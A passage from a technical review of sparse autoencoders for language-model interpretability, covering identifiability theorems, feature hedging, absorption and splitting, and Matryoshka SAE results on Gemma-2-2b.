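The theorem does not prove that atomic features exist. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge that one could take so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumptions. It also requires exact reconstruction, which no SAE achieves, and a dictionary of the right size, which nobody knows. They therefore prove another theorem about dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. A nearly optimal dictionary of size m comes close to feature i whenever

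pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Common features should therefore appear even in small dictionaries and remain in larger ones, a prediction that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg went on to test on trained SAEs.

The number of features guaranteed to be recovered can be rather low. If the share of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², this number grows with the square root of the dictionary size m, so a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees only ten times as many features. In the paper's simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger fraction than guaranteed.

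### Features that occur together

The theorem for small dictionaries also assumes that every feature is sometimes active without any given other one. Jazz and music break this rule, because jazz never occurs without music. Write m and j for their directions, and z and w for their activations. For any λ ≥ 0,

zm + wj = (z + λw)m + w(j − λm)

Both sides have the same number of active features, none negative, and both features fire on the same inputs as before. But the jazz direction has changed from j to j − λm, so its overlap with music can be positive, zero or negative. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg show that a large enough dictionary still recovers which inputs each feature fires on, even though the directions are no longer unique. So for a concept and its subtype, the size and even the sign of a secondary loading can be as arbitrary as the angle of rotation was for normal factors. Choosing the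 λ that makes the two directions perpendicular would be a convention.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on how often features can occur together. The limit applies to the share of one feature's inputs on which another is also active. With n features, the largest such share over all pairs has to be well below 1/√n, which is 6 per cent for 256 features and 1.6 per cent for 4,096. If each input also has only a few features, each with substantial average strength, and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the data determine the directions almost uniquely. The only remaining ambiguity is that another valid dictionary may split a feature into several parts.

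Chen and colleagues then trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 48 dimensions. The share of features recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n. Co-occurrence is 100 per cent for jazz and music, because every text about jazz is also about music, so this theorem doesn't cover any dictionary with both general and specific concepts.

### Knowing the directions is not enough

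Two training runs can learn the same directions and still differ in which features are active. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary. In a simple two-dimensional version, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (1, 1) equals the first direction plus the second, and it also equals 0.75 times the third plus 0.75 times the fourth. Both descriptions use two features and leave no error, so the training objective of a TopK SAE with K = 2 doesn't favour either. An L1 penalty would favour the second, whose activations have the smaller sum, but that preference comes from the researcher's choice of penalty and isn't evidence about the network.

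The construction shows only that such dictionaries exist. Nelson and colleagues also give a condition that prevents the problem. Take two random inputs and collect all the features active on either. For any list of weights v on these features, the dictionary D must nearly preserve length:

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

For two features, the smallest possible δ is the absolute cosine between their directions, so a small δ means they are nearly perpendicular. Features that never appear in such a collection can overlap by any amount. If two SAEs both satisfy the condition, reconstruct the data well, and have sufficiently varied activations, their directions and activations must nearly agree, apart from order and sign. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

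Near-perpendicularity is sufficient for this result, but Nelson and colleagues do not show that it is necessary. When they checked the proof by computer, they found that one assumption about the variety of activations was too weak. They replaced it, and the theorem's conclusion stayed the same. The theorem concerns agreement between training runs, and two runs could agree on directions that the network does not use. Nelson and colleagues also built an SAE that encourages near-perpendicularity during training.

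Even when the data determine the activations, an SAE's simple encoder may fail to find them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs that use the same weights for encoding and decoding and have no offsets or penalty. One example is the same as the layer of two neurons and three concepts, except for its orientation. If the concepts have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the best SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. In another example, two concepts with opposite directions have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. No encoder could recover the original strengths in that example, because the first concept alone at strength 0.2 would produce the same vector. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers everything in the limit where concepts are so rare that almost every input contains at most one.

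### Sparse activations without strict loadings

The theorems about large dictionaries assume limits on how many features are active together, how often particular features co-occur, and how much their directions overlap. They do not assume that a feature corresponds to one human concept. They also allow every neuron to depend on every feature, so the decoder table need not contain zeros.

Suppose a network represents tigers along a direction that has a cosine of 0.2 with its direction for cars. If the assumptions of the uniqueness theorem hold, the correct dictionary preserves that overlap. Forcing the cosine to zero would make the concept table tidier but the dictionary incorrect. By the same theorem, the dictionary would also contain a feature that people can describe only as a blend of two concepts, if the network uses one. Identifiability is therefore a good argument for sparse activations,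 but it gives no reason to remove every secondary loading. Nelson and colleagues' condition favours small overlaps between features that fire together, but does not require those overlaps to be zero.

### Data without privileged axes

Some data have no true axes. In 1947 Thurstone drew a diagram of points spread evenly inside a circle and wrote, as Rohe and Zeng recount, that it "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". The points are not normally distributed, but their kurtosis is 2 along every axis, so varimax gives every angle the same value. Maxwell's theorem does not apply because the two coordinates are dependent, since a point at the far right of the circle can't also be near the top.

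Language models contain similar patterns. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE features with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

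Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are not active at the same time, such as breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible. Two coordinates describe it completely, but both are non-zero at almost every point, so an SAE with a sparsity penalty tends to learn many directions around the circle and use only one or a few at a time.

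More recently, Nelson and colleagues described SAEs in general as covering curved surfaces with flat patches, and listed conditions under which each patch is identifiable. Three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on an evenly filled circle exactly, with at most two active features and no negative activations. This example does not meet the conditions, because three directions in one plane can't all be nearly perpendicular to one another. Turning all three directions by 10 degrees works equally well, so two training runs can learn different directions without either being wrong.

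The weekdays are less ambiguous, because seven separate points give an SAE seven natural directions. Suppose the days lie evenly on a flat circle and each feature fires for one day. The activation table then has one non-zero entry per input, which looks like perfect simple structure. But the Monday direction has these cosines with the directions for all seven days:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
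|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

The seven values add up to zero, but the overlaps are far too large to count as small secondary loadings. They place Monday next to Sunday and Tuesday, and almost opposite Thursday and Friday. If a researcher set them to zero to get seven clean features, the dictionary would lose the order of the week.

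## What one concept per feature costs when concepts occur together

Most of the uniqueness theorems apply to dictionaries with a feature for every concept. Real dictionaries are probably smaller, and the researcher also limits how many features can be active at once. Under these limits, features that mix concepts can reconstruct activations better than pure ones, even if the network keeps its concepts perfectly separate. Researchers can measure the difference on artificial data, where they choose the concepts and how often these occur together.

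### The price of purity

Mencattini and colleagues describe an SAE by its rate R (the average number of active features per input), its distortion D (the average squared reconstruction error), and its polysemanticity P. They prove that a stricter limit on P can never reduce the smallest error achievable at a given rate, or the smallest rate achievable at a given error. This holds for any data, because a stricter limit leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from. But the best remaining dictionary may be as good as the best one before, so a stricter limit may not increase the error or the rate.

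To calculate the cost, they make some simplifying assumptions. Concepts have perpendicular directions and are either absent or present at strength 1. The SAE has no bias terms, which are the learned offsets b and c in the earlier formulas. Each feature contains a concept fully or not at all. If every feature is pure, fires only when its concept is present, and has no duplicates, then

D + R = average number of concepts present per input

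Each feature active on an input adds 1 to the rate and removes one concept from the error, which lowers the distortion by 1. A pure dictionary can therefore lower its distortion by 1 only by activating one more feature. Any concept without a feature adds its full frequency to the error.

This law does not apply to mixed features, because one active feature can account for two concepts. Suppose a network represents doctors (i), hospitals (j) and football (k), and the SAE has only two features, which can both be active at once. These invented shares show how often the concepts occur together.

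| Concepts present | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| Doctors only | 0.05 |
| Hospitals only | 0.08 |
| Football only | 0.30 |
| Doctors and hospitals | 0.20 |
| Doctors and football | 0.01 |
| Hospitals and football | 0.02 |
| All three | 0.05 |
| None | 0.29 |

The best pure dictionary leaves out doctors, the rarest concept, and has an error of 0.31. Now replace its hospital feature with one that fires when a doctor and a hospital are both present, and that writes both directions. On the 0.20 + 0.05 of inputs that contain both, the error falls by 1, because the doctor no longer goes missing. On the 0.08 + 0.02 that contain a hospital but no doctor, the error rises by 1, because the new feature stays off. The net gain is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. In general, mixing i into the feature for j wins when

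p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(j) + p(jk)

where p(ij) is the share of inputs that contain i and j but not k, and so on.

| Dictionary | Rate | Error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals; football | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.04 |
| Doctors with hospitals; football | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

The mixed dictionary has lower error and uses fewer active features. No pure dictionary with two features can match its error. A larger pure dictionary can, but by the conservation law it would need at least 1.04 − 0.16 = 0.88 active features per input. If only one feature may be active at a time, the condition becomes p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(j), and the gain from mixing rises to 0.17.

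Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts present per input. They allowed between one and eight active features, added an impurity penalty of varying strength, and used seven random seeds. Purer dictionaries had larger errors for a given limit on active features, and needed more active features to stay within a given error limit. Twenty directions cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the trade-off does not seem to depend on concepts having perpendicular directions, although the exact conservation law does.

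### The best size for a small secondary loading

These calculations compare a feature that contains all of a second concept with one that contains none of it. They don't directly cover a secondary loading of 0.2. A short calculation, which is not from the papers, can cover that case.

Suppose concepts 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂, each has strength 1 when present, and concept 2 has no feature. A feature fires at strength 1 exactly when concept 1 is present, and its direction is v₁ + wv₂. Whenever it fires, the reconstruction contains an amount w of concept 2, while the true amount is 1 or 0. The average squared error along v₂ on these inputs is

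P(2 given 1) × (1 − w)² + [1 − P(2 given 1)] × w²

This is smallest at

w = P(2 given 1)

A bias term changes the answer, because it adds a constant amount of concept 2 to every reconstruction. The best constant is the average amount on inputs where the feature is off, which is P(2 given not 1). The feature then has to supply only the difference:

w = P(2 given 1) − P(2 given not 1)

This is the slope from an ordinary regression of concept 2 on concept 1. It is zero when the concepts are independent and negative when they occur together less often than they would by chance.

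In the hospital example, 0.35 of inputs contain a hospital and 0.25 contain both a hospital and a doctor, so the best secondary loading on doctors is 0.25/0.35 = 0.71 without a bias and 0.62 with one. The inequality of Mencattini and colleagues is the same rule with w rounded to 0 or 1. Its left side is the share of inputs with both concepts and its right side is the share with j but not i, so mixing is better when i is present on more than half of the inputs that contain j.

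A loading of this kind is right on average but wrong on every input. Without a bias, the hospital feature adds 0.71 of the doctor concept whenever the text mentions a hospital, whether or not it also mentions a doctor. This is informative about the text an SAE was trained on, but it misdescribes what the network represents on a particular input, though with a smaller error than the alternatives.

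The calculation also gives the error added by setting the loading to zero. With a bias, the best loading removes a fraction of the error along v₂ equal to the squared correlation between the two concepts. This fraction is 41 per cent for doctors and hospitals, whose correlation is 0.64, but only 1 per cent for a correlation of 0.1. Removing one small secondary loading therefore adds very little error, though these errors can add up in a dictionary that lacks features for thousands of concepts.

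### Joint occurrence or correlation

Researchers disagree about what causes the mixing. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes it to correlation between concepts. Mencattini and colleagues reply that joint occurrence causes it, and that correlation is at best a proxy for joint occurrence.

Feature hedging occurs when a feature mixes in a second concept because the dictionary is too small to hold both. Chanin and colleagues studied it with a single feature and two perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions. Concept 1 was present on 25 per cent of inputs, and they varied how often concept 2 accompanied it. Their SAE had a bias, so the second formula applies.

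| Relation between the concepts | P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | Predicted w | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No mixing |
| Concept 2 occurs only with concept 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter of the main loading |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

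The signs all agree. In the independent case, the bias learned 0.2 of concept 2, as the calculation predicts. The one visible discrepancy is a quarter where the formula predicts 0.2, probably because the formula holds the feature's activation fixed. In the trained SAE, the encoder also responded to concept 2, so inputs with both concepts activated the feature more strongly and had more influence on its direction. Allowing for this raises the prediction to about 0.24, even without a bias.

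The L1 penalty removed positive mixing only when concept 2 sometimes occurred alone. A feature that contains some of concept 2 then fires on extra inputs, which increases the penalty. If concept 2 never occurs without concept 1, or if the mixing is negative, there are no extra activations to penalise. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two features, it recovered both concepts perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated.

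Mencattini and colleagues' argument for using joint occurrence rather than correlation depends on their assumption that the SAE has no bias. If two independent concepts are each present on 60 per cent of inputs, the best secondary loading without a bias is 0.6, even though the concepts are uncorrelated. With a bias, the best secondary loading is zero, because the bias supplies the 0.6. Most SAEs have a bias, so correlation is the better guide to what they learn.

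They also argue that strong correlation need not lead to mixing, but this assumes that a feature contains either all of a second concept or none of it. Suppose two concepts each occur on 1 per cent of inputs, and each is present on 40 per cent of the inputs where the other occurs. Their correlation is 0.39, but a feature that contains all of the second concept is worse than a pure one because the concepts accompany each other less than half the time. A feature with a secondary loading of 0.4 is better than either.

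For rare concepts, the two explanations give nearly the same result. If two concepts each occur in 1 per cent of inputs, and concept 2 occurs in 30 per cent of the inputs that contain concept 1, the formulas give 0.30 and 0.29. The bias matters most for common concepts and for negative loadings, which cannot occur without it in this calculation.

Even with a bias, w can't fall below −P(2 given not 1). For a concept present on 1 per cent of inputs, this limit is about −0.01, whereas a positive loading can approach 1. Hedging on rare concepts should therefore produce some large positive secondary loadings and only tiny negative ones. Features that share a main concept will often also share the concepts that occur with it, so their secondary loadings are more likely to have the same sign than to cancel. This mechanism differs from the random scatter of associations that Beauducel had in mind,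 and it gives no reason to expect buffered simple structure.

### Too few active features

A dictionary with a feature for every concept can still mix concepts if too few features are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) began with five perpendicular concepts in 20 dimensions. Each was present in 40 per cent of inputs, so an input contained two concepts on average. Concept 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

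An SAE with five features, two of them active per input on average, recovered all five concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then initialized an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8 active features. The features for concepts 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of concept 0, but no component of one another. The component was negative when the correlation was −0.4, and the features did not mix when the correlation was zero. With an average below 1.7 active features, the features barely resembled the concepts.

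A larger test had 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 concepts per input.

| Active features allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every feature is a mixture |
| 11 | Every feature matches one concept |
| 18 | Many features are correct, others are mixtures |

When both were limited to five active features, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true concept directions had an error of 4.88. People usually compare SAE designs by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

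The damage was also hard to undo. When the number of active features started at two and rose gradually to 11 during training, many features were still wrong at the end, but the SAE found the right ones when the number started at 20 and fell to 11. A dictionary can also have both too few features and too few active features. With only 25 features for the 50 concepts, the purest dictionaries had about 7.6 active features, which is how many of the 25 most common concepts were present on average. Even these dictionaries mixed in some of the other 25 concepts.

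Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for an SAE without biases, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE may activate. Adding a little of an omitted concept to a feature that is already active lowers the error. They remark that the concepts only need to occur together, not be correlated, which agrees with Mencattini and colleagues. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiment showed no mixing at zero correlation, and the mixing in the proof is always positive, so the proof can't explain the negative loadings they observed. The most likely explanation is again the bias, which the trained SAEs had and the proof leaves out.

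They warn that a feature for French poetry could contain a nonsensical negative amount of Harry Potter. Given the limit on negative loadings, this amount would probably be very small, because Harry Potter is rare in ordinary text. But large negative loadings are possible in their five-concept test, because the concepts were present on 40 per cent of inputs.

Nobody knows how many concepts are present on an average input to a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating this number from the average absolute cosine between pairs of feature directions, since features that mix in the same concept point in more similar directions. On the artificial data, this average was lowest when the number of active features matched the true number of concepts per input. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The average cosine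 rose sharply once the number of active features per input fell below about 200, and the features also detected labelled concepts best at around that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features per input.

The agreement with labelled concepts makes this estimate more convincing than the cosines alone would. A researcher who minimises the cosines assumes that the true directions are nearly perpendicular. That assumption is itself a kind of simple structure, and it would be wrong for the circle of weekdays. For some SAEs the average cosine was also nearly flat over a wide range of settings, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too low.

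### Hedging in language models

When the true concepts aren't known, researchers can look for hedging by enlarging the dictionary. If a feature contains part of a missing concept, it should lose that part when the concept gets its own feature. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new features and trained for another 250 million. They also trained a copy on the same text without adding features. They measured how much each old feature's direction differed between the two versions along the new features' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

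The dictionaries tested on Gemma-2-2b had from 128 to 65,536 features. The measure was much higher for those with 4,096 features or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536. Width affected it far more than the number of active features did. When a single feature was added to a dictionary of 8,192, it came to respond to CSS style sheets in HTML code. The old feature that lost the most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a style sheet. Its secondary loading on style sheets had apparently substituted for the missing feature.

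Making a dictionary larger leads to another problem, absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested sets of features, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own. But the smallest sets are narrow dictionaries, so hedging increases. Hedging adds some of a specific concept to a general feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts some.

Chanin and colleagues tried to make these two effects cancel. They used one general concept, present on 25 per cent of inputs, and three specific concepts, each present on 15 per cent of the inputs with the general one. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary's loss, the effects roughly cancelled and the features were nearly pure. When the specific concepts had frequencies of 2, 20 and 50 per cent, no single weight worked for all three. With the best compromise, the general feature still had a slightly positive loading on the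 most common specific concept and a slightly negative one on the rarest.

The cancellation here happens within a single loading, unlike in buffered simple structure, and leaves that loading close to zero. On Gemma-2-2b, moderately reducing the weight of the inner dictionaries improved several benchmark scores, though *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later advised against using one of those benchmarks.

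### A larger synthetic test

SynthSAEBench combines these difficulties at a more realistic scale. Its 16,384 concepts lie in 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees. In each tree, a specific concept can occur only with the more general one above it, and two branches of the same parent never occur together. They also added weak random correlations. An input contains 34 concepts on average, and a few concepts are far more common than the rest.

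They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 features each, varied the number of active features from 15 to 45, and used five random seeds for each setting. They used the F1 score to measure how closely each feature's activations matched the occurrences of its best-matching concept. F1 combines the share of the feature's activations that are correct with the share of the concept's occurrences that the feature detects, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

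The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained some information that a linear detector could extract but the SAEs did not.

The ranking of the designs fits the trade-off between purity and error. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the concepts best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs did the reverse. They choose their active features one at a time and subtract each feature's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the concepts overlapped more, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations even better, but its features matched the concepts less well. Stronger correlations between concepts also improved reconstruction and slightly lowered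 F1 for most designs, though the effect was smaller.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the fault must lie with SAEs and their training, because the artificial activations satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs by construction. This is persuasive, but the same construction makes pure features the right answer, so the benchmark can't show whether a language model's own concepts are equally pure. And when an SAE has a quarter as many features as concepts, minimising the reconstruction error should produce some mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard recovering the concepts with a narrow dictionary as the problem to solve.

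### Mixtures in the network and mixtures in the dictionary

A secondary loading in a trained dictionary can therefore arise because the network's own directions for two concepts overlap, or because the SAE mixes perpendicular directions for concepts that occur together in its training text. In the calculation above, the best loading depends only on the frequencies, so a hospital feature's loading of 0.6 on doctors may reflect how often hospitals and doctors occur together in the text more than how the network represents them.

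Overlap between the true directions and mixing caused by correlation can also add up. In one version of the five-concept test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the true directions small positive and negative overlaps. The features again acquired some of concept 0, with the same sign as the correlation, on top of those overlaps. The researchers subtracted the true overlaps from the measured cosines to show this effect. Nobody can do this for a language model, because the true directions are unknown.

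To test whether a loading comes from hedging, a researcher can change the conditions that produce hedging and see whether the loading changes. Adding features tests whether the loading stands in for a missing concept, as in the style sheet example. Allowing more features to be active at once tests whether the sparsity limit is too strict. A researcher can also keep the network fixed and train a new SAE on text in which the two concepts occur together less often. A loading caused by hedging should then fall roughly in line with P(2 given 1) − P(2 given not 1), while one caused by the network's geometry should stay about the same.

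Mencattini and colleagues also conclude that, under their assumptions, reducing polysemanticity without increasing error or the number of active features requires changing the training data, not the SAE's design or training method. This is too strong as general advice, because their results hold the dictionary's size fixed and Chanin and colleagues' two-concept example needed only one more feature. But extra features do not always help. In Cui and colleagues' examples, the SAE loses concepts even though each has a feature. If two concepts always occur together at the same strengths, no amount of data or extra features can separate them, and a single feature for the pair is as accurate a description as the activations allow.

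## Observations of trained dictionaries: splitting, absorption and stability

In real language models, many departures from one concept per feature involve a general concept and a special case of it, such as punctuation marks and commas. Researchers can find these departures without labelling every feature if they compare dictionaries trained with different sizes or random starting points.

### Feature splitting

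In 2023 Bricken and colleagues noticed that a concept with one feature in a small dictionary often has several in a larger one. Their 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that writes computer data as ordinary letters and digits. Their 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and their 16,384-feature dictionary had many more.

Of the three features produced by the split, one fired mainly on letters in base64 strings and another on digits. This distinction helps the model predict text because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a digit is never another digit. The third feature was initially unexplained, but it turned out to respond to strings that decode to readable text. One clue was a fragment that decodes to six spaces in a row. Splitting can therefore reveal real distinctions that researchers had not thought to look for.

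Splitting can also leave a dictionary with no feature for the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. Each specific feature then has to include the general direction. If the directions for punctuation, commas and full stops are mutually perpendicular and equal in length, the comma feature points halfway between the punctuation and comma directions and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The full-stop feature also has a cosine of 0.71 with the punctuation direction, and the two features have a cosine of 0.5 with each other.

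In the activation table, this dictionary looks like perfect simple structure, because each punctuation mark activates one feature. In the concept table, every feature loads as heavily on punctuation as on its own mark. Because the punctuation loadings are all positive, they do not cancel when the three features are averaged, and the average has a cosine of 0.87 with punctuation, higher than any single feature has. Thurstone would have looked for such a general factor in the correlations between the specific ones. Here the specific features never fire together, so the evidence for it comes from the angles between their directions. Bricken and colleagues found that related features form tight clusters of similar directions.

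*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. In its experiments, features merged as well as split when the dictionary grew, so the refinements did not form a tree.

### Feature absorption

Sometimes the general feature survives but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied these failures with a spelling task. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed Gemma-2-2b a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the model's activations at that word. They looked for the SAE feature whose direction was closest to the probe's, mostly in public SAEs from Google DeepMind.

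One SAE had a feature that detected words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although a probe for the same property classified that word correctly. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature usually did. It therefore added about as much along the probe's direction to the reconstruction as the main feature usually would.

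Chanin and colleagues then switched off one feature at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S component from its direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. This is a reason for caution about rounding small secondary loadings to zero. A loading of 0.12 looks negligible in the concept table, but a feature's contribution is its loading multiplied by its activation. Here the small loading accounted for nearly all of the effect.

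A word counted as absorbed if the probe identified its letter, all the letter's own features stayed off, and one other feature at least slightly aligned with the probe had a much larger effect than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right. All of the hundreds of SAEs tested showed absorption, including L1 and TopK designs on other models. The rate was higher when dictionaries were wider or had fewer active features.

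Bussmann and colleagues later measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a Batch TopK SAE with 65,536 features, 40 of them active on an average token. The true rate may be higher, because the method misses words on which the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed concept.

Chanin and colleagues also saw ordinary splitting, such as separate features for capital and lower-case L. They thought this did little harm because both features are easy to identify. Absorption is harder to notice because the strongest examples of the S feature all begin with S and don't show that "short" is missing.

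### Why optimal dictionaries break up hierarchies

Suppose a network represents dogs and labradors with perpendicular directions of length 1. Every labrador is a dog, so an input with a labrador contains both directions. The table compares a dictionary that has one feature per concept to a dictionary after absorption.

| Input | Dog feature | Labrador feature | Dog feature after absorption | Labrador feature after absorption |
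|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Another dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After absorption, the labrador feature points halfway between the two concepts, so an activation of 1.41 reconstructs both. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the activations for a labrador add up to 2 without absorption and 1.41 with it, so the L1 penalty favours absorption. Absorption can also help a TopK SAE, because it frees one of the k active slots for another concept.

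Chanin and colleagues prove that each step towards full absorption lowers the penalty if the labrador direction can grow longer. With lengths fixed, the activations for a labrador add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), where δ is the amount of "dog" moved into the labrador direction. This sum also keeps falling as δ rises from 0 to 1.

Experiments on artificial data with four perpendicular concepts confirmed the absorption effect. An SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept (the specific one) occurred only with another (the general one). Absorption was partial if the specific concept sometimes occurred alone. If it did so 5 per cent of the time, the general concept's feature still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

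Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general rule for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty and non-negative activations. An optimal feature never fires only while another is active. For two features A and B that are sometimes both off, the condition is

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest activation of B while A is off) / (average activation of B)

where θ is the angle between their directions. Let A be dogs and B labradors. The labrador feature never fires while the dog feature is off, so the right side is zero. The condition then holds only if the cosine is 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both features.

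The left side measures how much absorption would reduce the total activation. Moving a small amount δ of "dog" into the labrador direction lowers the dog activation by δ and raises the labrador activation by about δ cos θ, so the total falls by about δ(1 − cos θ). If labradors could occur without dogs, the altered direction would add some unwanted "dog" on those inputs, and the dog feature could not remove it because activations cannot be negative.

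Splitting and absorption both solve the problem by making the features mutually exclusive. Splitting gives every breed its own feature. Absorption keeps the old dog feature for the remaining breeds, so Dorrell describes it as splitting with a category for "none of the others". Mutually exclusive features with perpendicular directions satisfy the condition, provided that they are sometimes all off at once. The method therefore produces exclusive categories even from a hierarchy, so finding them is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

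A strong sparsity penalty can instead remove the features for specific concepts. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for this opposite case, in which a single fruit feature replaces those for apples, bananas and pears. If k specific concepts are active and each differs from the shared direction by a detail of size α, the shared feature gives a lower total loss once the penalty strength λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). Above that threshold, the error from the lost detail, kα², is smaller than the penalty avoided by having k − 1 fewer activations, λ(k − 1).

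As in the labrador example, one feature that points straight at an input needs less total activation than several that add up to it. Dorrell shows that an L1 dictionary with enough features therefore has an optimal solution in which every training input gets its own feature, although inputs in the same direction from the offset b can share one. Each row of the activation table then has at most one non-zero entry, which is the strictest possible simple structure, but the dictionary is little more than a list of its training data. For the L1 objective, this contradicts the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return the network's true features.

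### Data unlike the training data

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using web text. About 3,700 features fired on more than 0.5 per cent of the test tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these features violated the condition on text like the training data.

On its own, this is weak evidence that the SAE is close to an optimum, because one input can be enough for a pair to pass. If the labrador feature fires at strength 1 on 5 per cent of inputs, a single input where it fires without the dog feature raises the right side of the condition to 20, and the pair passes at any angle. The comparison with other layers is more informative. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from other layers, more pairs failed at the most distant layers.

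| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that break the condition | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no failures, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One feature responds to foreign phrases in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". In French text, it fires so widely that a grammatical feature for words like "as" fires only when the foreign-phrase feature is also active. In Python code, a feature for islands and beaches fires only inside nested indentation, where a feature for stray spaces is also active.

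These hierarchies do not exist in the SAE's training data. A researcher who labelled the first feature "foreign words" would describe it well on English pages but learn almost nothing from its activation on a French page. Whether a feature stands for one concept therefore depends on the text as well as the dictionary, and features that appear to do so on the training data may not do so on other text.

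### Keeping the general feature

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to protect general features by reconstructing each input from five nested sets of features. The first set contains the first 2,048 features, the second the first 6,144, and the fifth all 65,536. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors. If the S feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature comes later, switching off the S feature on "short" makes the first reconstruction worse.

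They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and compared them with Batch TopK SAEs. With an average of 40 active features, the results were:

| Measure | Batch TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

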